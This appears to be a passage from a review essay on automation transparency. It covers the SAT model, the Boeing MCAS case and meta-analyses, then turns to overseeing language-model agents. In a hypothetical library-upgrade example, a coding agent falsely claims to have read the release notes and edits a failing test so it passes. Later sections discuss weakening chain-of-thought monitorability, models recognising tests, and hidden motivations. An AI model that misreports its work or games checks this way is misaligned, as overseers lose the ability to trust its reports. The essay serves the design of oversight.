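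Skraaning and colleagues trace how Boeing came to hide MCAS. In early design documents, the company considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, though not that it had activated. Boeing later merged this warning with the failure indicator for the speed trim system. Email requests to remove MCAS from the flight manual and training material followed. Boeing's meeting minutes include a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, approved the approach.

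Under the SAT model, a transparent version of MCAS might have shown pilots that it was moving the stabiliser at the tail (Level 1), that it was doing so because a sensor reading indicated too steep a climb (Level 2), and how far the nose would drop (Level 3). As with the missing rain in the quarry example, Level 2 is the most likely to have exposed the error, because pilots could have compared the sensor's reading with their other instruments.

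The case shows the danger of assuming that nobody will need to intervene. It also shows that commercial and regulatory pressure can determine how much operators learn about their equipment, which no laboratory study of displays would reveal.

The MCAS accidents cannot show that a better display would have saved the aircraft, because there is no comparison flight with the same fault and a different cockpit. Skraaning and colleagues believe that transparency could have helped the pilots tremendously, but they also point to other weaknesses, including reliance on too few sensors, poor sensor maintenance, and a cockpit that overloaded pilots and obscured problems. They speculate that MCAS might have been safe as a hidden system if it had required several sensors to agree. Another light in an overloaded cockpit might have gone unnoticed, and a message about MCAS would have meant little to pilots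 who had never heard of it. The lack of training and the lack of a display were separate failures, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from the accidents.

A single accident also doesn't show how often hidden automation works well, because nobody investigates the flights on which it does. MCAS was a single function that acted on one part of the aircraft, much like the protections and controllers in the first two nuclear experiments. The crashes therefore support showing operators what that kind of automation is doing, but they provide much less evidence about how to display an agent that runs a whole plant.

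## What the reviews and pooled analyses conclude

Several researchers have tried to combine the evidence on whether transparency generally helps operators, since no single accident or experiment can settle the question. They disagree, partly because they combined different experiments.

The first reviews were small. Bhaskara's 2017 report covered five studies from the IMPACT, RoboLeader and squad-robot projects. A 2020 journal article by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft also drew on five studies. *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) compared four models of transparency, including the original and dynamic SAT models. In 2022, Van de Merwe and colleagues systematically reviewed 17 studies.

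Two later projects were meta-analyses, which average effect sizes across studies. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) was one. The other was part of a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto (Rajabiyazdi, 2023, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*).

| Review | Studies | Method | Verdict |
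|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara, 2017 | 5 | Narrative | Reasons usually helped, but further information sometimes made performance worse |
| Bhaskara and colleagues, 2020 | 5 | Narrative | Emerging evidence of more accurate use; more transparency was not consistently better |
| Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020 | 5 | Comparison of models and their evidence | Validation incomplete or inconclusive |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, 2022 | 17 | Systematic search, counting directions of effect | Promising, without added workload |
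| Sargent and colleagues, 2023 | 81 | Meta-analysis | Large gain in accuracy, medium gain in speed |
| Rajabiyazdi, 2023 | 10 of 46 eligible | Meta-analysis | No established average gain in task performance |

The two reviews from 2020 had two of their five studies in common, so their verdicts are not fully independent.

### The promising trend

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments in safety-critical fields, published between 2000 and the start of 2021. They found 1,714 records and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. Eight used the SAT model, one used Lyons's framework, and the other eight drew on a mixture of sources. Because some papers gave too little statistical detail to average the results, the reviewers recorded whether each outcome improved, declined or stayed the same.

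Most of the changes were favourable, and only two studies found that transparency increased workload. The reviewers conclude that transparency is promising for awareness and performance when people respond to proposals or supervise an agent, but that the evidence is unclear for people who only monitor.

The claim about awareness is stronger than the results support. Only one of the six proposal studies measured awareness, and its two measures gave conflicting results. The reviewers say in their discussion that this is too little evidence for a conclusion. Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together. Three of those five had favourable results, including the nuclear study, although its third experiment found the opposite.

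The reviewers also report that no study found a decline in decision accuracy. But none of the studies they describe used RoboLeader, the agent whose operators accepted more bad advice when its fog warning included a timestamp. Their review relied on keywords and excluded technical reports, so it could easily miss relevant work. They also count an experiment with the Recommender as evidence of better decisions. This appears to be the 2021 experiment in which, according to the Western Australian group's later summary, people became worse at telling good advice from bad. The two descriptions may refer to different measures or different pairs of displays, but the review reports only an improvement.

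### Why an average can be inconclusive

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* included only randomised experiments and grouped them by how much information the transparent version added. Of the 46 eligible experiments, 30 measured task performance. The published result covers ten studies that compared a display with and without one type of information, such as the automation's status. According to the paper, these ten studies do not show that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies.

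This is compatible with the trend that van de Merwe and colleagues describe. Suppose six experiments each compare two groups of 50 people. Meta-analysts often express the gap between groups as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The six invented results are 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3.

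With groups of this size, only the first two results are statistically significant. A reviewer who tallies results by direction correctly records two improvements, four null results and no cases of harm, which looks promising. The average effect is 0.22, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.58, so a meta-analyst is also right to say that the average effect could be zero or a moderate benefit.

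The calculation uses a random-effects model, like the Western Australian group's. The more useful figure for a designer may be the prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in a new setting. In this example it runs from about −1.0 to 1.4, so a new transparent display could do serious harm or a lot of good. Rajabiyazdi concludes that there is little evidence that transparency is a "generalizable principle", a claim as much about variation between settings as about the average effect.

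Ten studies are too few to offer much hope of explaining the variation. Rajabiyazdi divided them by how many tasks participants had, which gave two studies with one task, two with two tasks and six with several. Dividing them by the skill required gave groups of one, eight and one. The analysis was also unfinished, as Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, or pooled the results for trust, workload or awareness.

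### The much larger effects in the other meta-analysis

Both meta-analyses averaged effect sizes, so counting methods can't explain the difference between them. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) lists the main results from Sargent and colleagues. Positive numbers mean an increase with transparency.

| Outcome | Overall | Routine work | When the automation failed |
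|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

If these are standardised differences like Cohen's *d*, the overall effect on errors is very large. The average person with the more transparent system would make fewer errors than about 84% of people without it.

The meta-analyses most likely reached different results because they measured different effects. Sargent and colleagues combined studies that introduced transparency with studies that increased it. Rajabiyazdi isolated the effect of adding one type of information, often to a display that already contained others. Showing goals, reasons and forecasts together could help a lot even if each addition does little. Rajabiyazdi's comparison is closer to the choice a designer faces when deciding whether to add another SAT level.

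Sargent and colleagues also combined very different kinds of transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which shares an author with their meta-analysis, lists displays of raw data, confidence ratings, and instructions about how an algorithm works as examples. Its two experiments show why averaging their effects could mislead. Students steered a simulated ship with advice from an aid that was right on 87.5% of the turns it recommended. When the instructions explained which factors the aid considered, students followed its advice more often and performed better than participants in an earlier study. Showing confidence estimates beside the advice had no benefit.

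Even the first result is unclear, because the researchers had also changed the aid's algorithm to account for collision-avoidance rules. Students may have followed its advice more often because the advice made more sense to them, not because it was explained.

The split between routine work and failures is the most useful part of the table for interface designers. Transparency reduced errors less than half as much when the automation failed as it did during routine work. This fits the Western Australian group's pooled analysis, in which transparency helped people accept good advice but did not reliably help them reject bad advice. The result here is more encouraging, because errors still fell when the automation failed.

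The figures for dependence are harder to explain because dependence rose most in the failure studies while errors fell. Depending on failed automation should usually cause errors. The two averages may come from different experiments, or some researchers may have counted dependence across a whole session that included a failure. Until someone separates these cases, the figure of 0.92 is a poor basis for claims about overreliance.

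The increase in trust is not evidence of better calibration, and it does not appear in every study. In Short's own two experiments, 208 and 163 participants decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow. They trusted the forecasts highly whether or not they could see the raw data.

### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, reports that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. It concludes that transparency does not always produce calibrated trust, and proposes adjusting the detail and timing of explanations to the risk and the operator's state. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies of automation that changes how much it does, but treated transparency only as a possible influence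 on the results and did not estimate its effect separately.

The SAT model assumes a link between situation awareness and task performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between the two. But this doesn't show that raising awareness will raise performance, because skilled operators may be good at both.

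### Weaknesses in the evidence

In 12 of the 17 studies reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues (71%), the participants had no expertise in the task, and most were students or local volunteers. The reviewers counted the participants in four studies as experts, but two of those studies used car drivers. Only the nuclear operators and airline pilots had professional training for the job.

Using novices probably exaggerates the benefit when the display shows people something a professional would already know, such as why a pump won't start. But it may understate how much the display helps people catch an agent's mistakes, because a professional can compare the agent's reasons with knowledge that a student lacks.

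The studies had between 10 and 176 participants. If an experimenter splits ten people into two groups of five, the difference between the groups has to be about 1.5 standard deviations to be statistically significant. With two groups of 88, about 0.3 is enough. Studies in which each person uses every display can detect smaller differences. Small studies therefore miss real benefits, which biases a count of significant results against transparency. But the small studies that do find a benefit tend to overestimate its size, and journals are more likely to publish them, so the average effect is biased in favour of transparency.

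Small samples may also hide extra workload caused by transparency. "Without added workload" mostly means that researchers looked for a significant increase and did not find one. An experiment with 30 people could easily miss a moderate increase, so this conclusion warrants more caution than the review's others.

Fifty-three percent of the studies were military, and most of those concerned unmanned aircraft or robots that support ground troops. Transparent displays suit these tasks unusually well because time, fuel and sensor range are easy to show as icons and bars. The benefit may be smaller where an agent's reasons are harder to summarise, as in medical diagnosis.

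The 17 studies are also not fully independent. Two used the IMPACT base-defence task, three used the squad robot, and two used the same kind of drone supervision. If a display suits one of these tasks especially well, a count of studies will include that advantage two or three times. The first five studies also came from the Army research programme that produced the SAT model. Researchers who develop a model may unintentionally build better displays for the conditions they expect to succeed.

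### Can an experiment count against the SAT model?

Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson raise a more basic problem, according to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary of their review. Researchers have interpreted the SAT levels differently and turned them into different displays, which may explain why similar experiments gave inconsistent results. Because the same item can belong to more than one level, a researcher can blame a disappointing result on the display or move the item to another level, so no result confirms or refutes the model.

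Two earlier results illustrate this. Predictions (Level 3) improved people's understanding of the squad robot's reasoning, which the model, read strictly, assigns to Level 2. Counting the forecast as one of the robot's reasons removes the conflict, but the same argument would explain away almost any result of this kind. Chen's group attributed the RoboLeader result to an ambiguous timestamp, which also left the model unchanged.

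The SAT model can be defended as a checklist of information for designers to consider, rather than a predictive theory. Bhaskara describes it in much this way, as guidance on what to communicate to the operator. A checklist can be useful without predicting anything, and a bad display doesn't refute the checklist behind it. This defence works when the three levels are used to organise requirements, as in the quarry example.

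Experimental results can count against the rest of the model. The 2014 claim that transparency calibrates trust and so improves decisions is a prediction, and the direct test of calibration by Gegoff and colleagues did not support it. The model's developers also use experiments as evidence in its favour, so unfavourable results have to count against it. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* presents the squad-robot and IMPACT studies as illustrations of the model's usefulness, and describes the improvement in operators' performance as consistent.

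Researchers can test a guide too, by checking whether people who follow it design better interfaces. Several teams could design a display for the same agent, half using the SAT model and half using only a list of the operator's decisions. Operators would then use all the displays with an agent that sometimes fails. If the SAT teams' displays did not help operators catch more errors or decide faster, the model would have failed as a guide. None of the 17 studies did anything like this. They all compared displays that gave more information with displays that gave less. Such comparisons can suggest that operators benefit from knowing more about an agent, but not that the SAT model is better than Lyons's framework or a designer's common sense for choosing what to tell them.

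## Applying the model to language-model agents

The robots and planners in the SAT experiments worked from goals, constraints and scores that researchers had written down, so a display could state the agent's reasons correctly. When the Recommender in the Western Australian task overlooked a condition, its explanation left the condition out too, so the explanation accurately reported the agent's reasoning even though it misdescribed the situation.

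In a language-model agent, a large language model (a program that generates text) chooses each action, such as opening a file or running a command. When the operator asks for a reason, the model generates that too. The reason may describe what led to the action, or it may only sound plausible. If such an agent planned the quarry search, ignored the rain, and wrote that it had allowed 20 minutes for it, the list of conditions would still match the map. The operator could find the error only by redoing the arithmetic, and most of a language-model agent's decisions involve no arithmetic to check.

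### Comprehension without faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the action. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan et al., 2026), a survey of methods for explaining language-model agents, lists faithfulness and usefulness to the reader as separate aims. A complete record of the model's calculations would be faithful but useless to an operator, while a clear, convincing explanation may give a reason that had nothing to do with the action.

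The 2014 definition of agent transparency requires the operator to comprehend the agent's reasoning process. This arguably implies that the displayed reasoning must be faithful, since nobody comprehends a reasoning process by learning a false account of it. But Chen and colleagues explicitly required accuracy only for status information, and the usual comprehension test could miss an unfaithful explanation. If the tester asks why the agent edited a file and marks the answer against the reason on the screen, an operator who has memorised an invented reason gets full marks. This couldn't happen with the squad robot, because the researchers controlled both its behaviour and its explanations.

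In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues treat the truthfulness and reliability of information as central to transparency. This is a better starting point for language-model agents, but the designer must still work out which information is truthful, which requires knowing where each item on the display comes from.

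### A coding agent upgrades a library

In this invented example, an online shop in Paris uses a library (a package of ready-made code) to handle dates. Version 5 fixes a security flaw. The operator, one of the shop's programmers, asks a coding agent to upgrade from version 4 without changing how the shop behaves.

Version 5 also stores times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) instead of local time. Paris is two hours ahead of UTC in summer, so an order placed at 00:30 on 1 July is now recorded as 22:30 on 30 June and goes on the wrong month's invoice. The release notes mention the change on line 410 of 640, but the agent's file-reading tool returned only the first 200 lines. The agent still writes that it has reviewed the release notes and found nothing that affects invoices. All 212 of the shop's tests pass because none uses an order placed just after midnight.

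| Level | Item on the display | Source | How far to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: upgrade to version 5 without changing the shop's behaviour | Operator's instruction | Accurate about what the operator asked for; the agent may have interpreted it differently |
| 1 | Plan: read the release notes, edit the code, run the tests, submit | Model's account | A statement of intent that the agent may not follow |
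| 1 | Current step: 14 files edited, tests finished | Log | Reliable for actions already taken |
| 2 | Evidence consulted: release notes, lines 1–200 of 640 | Log | Reliable about what the model received, but not about what influenced it |
| 2 | Reason: nothing in the release notes affects invoices | Model's account | A claim to check |
| 3 | Expected effect: invoices stay the same | Model's account | A forecast that is only as good as the evidence behind it |
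| 3 | Test results: 212 of 212 passed | Independent check | Reliable for the cases the tests cover |
| 3 | Risk: low. Confidence: 95% | Model's account | Of little use without a record of how earlier estimates turned out |

The operator can catch the error by comparing the two items at Level 2. The agent says it reviewed the notes, but the log shows that it received less than a third of them. If the designer had put only the model's account at Level 2, the interface would still have covered all three SAT levels but would have hidden the mistake.

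Users can trust a log this much only if software outside the agent writes it and the agent has no permission to change it. Even then, it records the agent's actions but not its reasons. Suppose one of the shop's tests did use an order placed just after midnight. The test fails after the upgrade, so the agent changes the expected date from 1 July to 30 June and writes that the test was out of date. The log shows the edit, but not whether the agent judged the old date to be wrong or changed it only to make the test pass.

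The operator doesn't have to know why the agent made a change before rejecting it. If a date is in question, they can check a real invoice to see which date is right. Designers can replace many questions about the agent's reasons with questions about its work by linking each claim to something the operator can inspect. The agent's reasons still matter when the operator decides how much freedom to give it next time, because an agent that hides failures needs closer supervision than one that misread a date.

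The display should mark tests that the agent wrote or edited, because they aren't independent checks. A stated confidence of 95% becomes informative when the interface shows the agent's record beside it. If 31 of the last 40 upgrades that the agent gave 95% confidence worked, the operator should expect a success rate closer to 78%.

### Does written reasoning reflect what the model does?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers have come to depend on this text, known as the chain of thought. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation that tests models before their release, describes the usual monitoring arrangement in a 2026 post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. One advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends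 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The report's finding that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning bears directly on SAT Level 2. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, estimating difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems of about six minutes at most.

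The developers have noticed the same change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has reported a less monitorable chain of thought in Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI and OpenAI were both describing Astra, so their agreement is weak evidence about models in general, but Anthropic's result comes from a different model. A 2025 position paper had asked developers to evaluate and report the monitorability of their models' chains of thought. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote that paper.

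This evidence weakens one argument for believing that the reasons models write down are complete, though it doesn't show that those reasons are usually false. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out its working, the decisive steps have to appear somewhere in the text, where an overseer can look for them. Models can now solve more problems without writing out their working. A programmer might need five minutes to realise that a switch to UTC would move midnight orders to the wrong day. A model that can silently do mathematics that would take a person 40 minutes could plausibly notice this problem, dismiss it, and write nothing about it.

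To complete the whole upgrade, however, the agent has to open files, edit them and run tests, and each of these actions leaves an entry in the log whatever the model writes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability by what overseers can learn from a system's "actions, outputs, and other available evidence", not from its reasoning alone. Monitorability differs from SAT transparency in that a system can be easy to monitor and still have an opaque interface. For example, a second program may catch an agent's errors from thousands of log entries that no operator could comprehend.

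### Turning internal activity into text

If a model's text leaves out part of its reasoning, researchers can try to read its internal activity instead, which consists of long lists of numbers called activations. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method for translating activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the language model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, because a good description should contain enough information to rebuild the activation.

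Anthropic used the method to look for things its models registered but did not write. One test checked whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the descriptions contained signs that the model recognised it was being tested, though its written reasoning never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. This matters when evaluating an interface with a real agent, because an agent that recognises a trial may behave differently in it than it does at work.

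These figures depend on the translations, which are sometimes wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. Some descriptions include invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the original text. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

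The method also misses a lot. Anthropic gave automated auditors a model that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors with the translations, but without the model's training data, uncovered the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

The amount of text generated is another obstacle. Translating one activation produces hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments). At 300 tokens per activation, translating every step of a 20,000-token run would produce about six million tokens.

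Lindsey's December 2026 account makes this work more urgent, since models now do more of their processing without writing it out. Anthropic has used the translations to audit models before release, but in May it considered them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. A translated activation would give the shop's programmer reasonable grounds to recheck the invoices, but it should not appear in the "reason" field as though it established why the agent acted.

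### What early users want to see

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 early adopters of systems in which several language-model agents work together. All 13 had built such a system and worked for the same large technology company, eight in technical jobs such as software development and five in non-technical ones such as product management. The team asked participants how they understood transparency and grouped the answers by theme, without starting from the SAT levels or any other fixed framework.

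The participants disagreed about who needs transparency and what it consists of. One thought multi-agent systems were still too new for transparency aimed at ordinary users, and wanted developers to see the inner workings so they could fix faults. Another wanted full detail for developers and higher-level summaries for everyone else. A third asked for logs that would let both groups follow the agents' communication step by step.

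Several also wanted systems to state their limits. One remarked that products list what they can do but very rarely what they can't. This request fits the SAT model awkwardly, because the three levels mostly describe a particular plan. For example, it is useful to know that the agent cannot see the warehouse's code even before any plan exists, but a designer who worked only through the levels might leave this out.

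The interviews are good evidence of what builders ask for, but not of what helps an operator. The participants knew far more about their systems than most users would, and nobody measured whether they caught an agent's errors. Preferences can also mislead, since participants in the second IMPACT experiment performed best with the display they rated lowest for usability.

Raza and colleagues point out that most explanation methods cover a single output, whereas an agent's result depends on a sequence of actions. They propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, a standard record of a finished task that contains a summary of the plan, each tool's inputs and outputs, and digital fingerprints of the evidence, which change if anyone alters a file afterwards. In the library example, the packet would put "read the release notes" beside a tool record of 200 lines. The fingerprint would prove which version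 of the notes the agent opened, but not that the notes affected its decision.

Unless the interface produces the packet before the operator approves the change, the packet is more useful to an auditor investigating a bad invoice in August than to an operator who could have prevented it in June. The survey by Raza and colleagues includes no user study, which they leave to future work. They organise transparency by their own five questions (what, why, how, when and for whom) rather than by the SAT model. Woodgate and colleagues also use their own scheme, but one method they list, making clear an agent's current actions, plans, reasoning process and predicted outcomes, matches the SAT levels almost item for item.

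The interviews and the survey can help a designer list what to display, but they don't measure hits or correct rejections. The controlled experiments on SAT displays don't provide that evidence for language-model agents either, because the explanations they tested were faithful by design. Tatasciore and colleagues found that even accurate confidence labels did not improve decisions overall, and a figure that a language model generates about itself is not guaranteed to be accurate.

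A suitable experiment would show programmers recorded runs of a coding agent, some with errors and some with false accounts of what the agent did. One group would see the agent's account, a second would see the log and independent checks, and a third would see everything. If the third group caught fewer errors than the second, it would mean that the agent's account had led programmers to dismiss justified doubts.

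### One operator, many agents

Companies can run many agents at once, and each works much faster than a ground robot. Suppose a programmer oversees 20 coding agents, and each takes one action worth checking every minute. The programmer then has 1,200 actions to check an hour, or three seconds for each. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people with the fuller display took 13.5 seconds on average to choose correctly between two vehicles. At that pace, the programmer would check about 270 actions an hour, less than a quarter of the total. A change to a program also usually takes longer to judge than a choice between two vehicles.

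Even an operator who read everything could miss some problems. Woodgate and colleagues point out that the behaviour of a group of agents emerges from their interactions, so an observer can't always infer it from the agents individually. For example, one agent might correctly convert the shop's orders to UTC while another correctly keeps the warehouse on local time. Both agents' tests would pass, but parcels would leave on the wrong day. To catch this, an operator would need a display of the whole team that shows which agent is changing what (Level 1), which agents rely on each other's work (Level 2), and what will happen when the changes are combined (Level 3).

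#### Summaries

A summary lets the operator skip most of the detail, and some of Naik's participants asked for one, but this is evidence only of a preference. If the model writes the summary, it can repeat the false claim about the release notes and leave out the line count that exposes it. A summary assembled from logs and checks would be safer, for example "14 files changed, 212 tests passed, release notes 31% read". The last item should appear by default, because people in the Western Australian experiments requested more detail when a task looked difficult, and this task looks easy.

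#### Alerts

Alerts direct the operator's attention to the few agents that need it. The nearest controlled evidence comes from the drone supervision studies, where people had better awareness and a lower workload when the drones showed their flight paths or sent messages about the help they needed. But those drones reported their needs correctly, whereas a language-model agent that has overlooked a problem will not ask for help with it. An outside monitor can raise the alert, but AISI's findings suggest that monitors that depend on written reasoning will miss more problems as models improve.

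False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose that 6 of the 1,200 actions in an hour are harmful, and that a monitor catches 5 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The operator receives about 65 alerts, of which only 5 are real, which would encourage disuse of the monitor. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 11 alerts, nearly half of them real. Simple rules about actions may come closer to this lower rate than judgements about motives, because software can check the log for facts such as "the agent edited a test" or "the agent read part of a file that its plan depends on".

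#### Approval points

Woodgate and colleagues list explicit inspection points among the ways to make a multi-agent system transparent to people. The agent works freely until it reaches one, then waits for the operator. The best place for an inspection point is just before a step that is hard to undo, such as sending invoices to customers, rather than one that is easy to reverse, such as editing a copy of the shop's code. If each of the 20 agents reaches an inspection point once every two hours, the operator has 10 decisions an hour and six minutes for each, enough to read all three levels and open an invoice.

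The SAT experiments studied approval decisions more than any other kind. Fuller displays made people more willing to agree with an agent but didn't reliably help them reject wrong advice. A bare "approve" button risks the same result. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, people were good at finding errors in an explanation when they had to answer a question about them after every mission. An approval screen could similarly ask a specific question, such as whether the agent has read all of the release notes, before letting the user approve or reject the upgrade. The participants in that experiment weren't supervising a language-model agent, and the question works only if the answer comes from the log.
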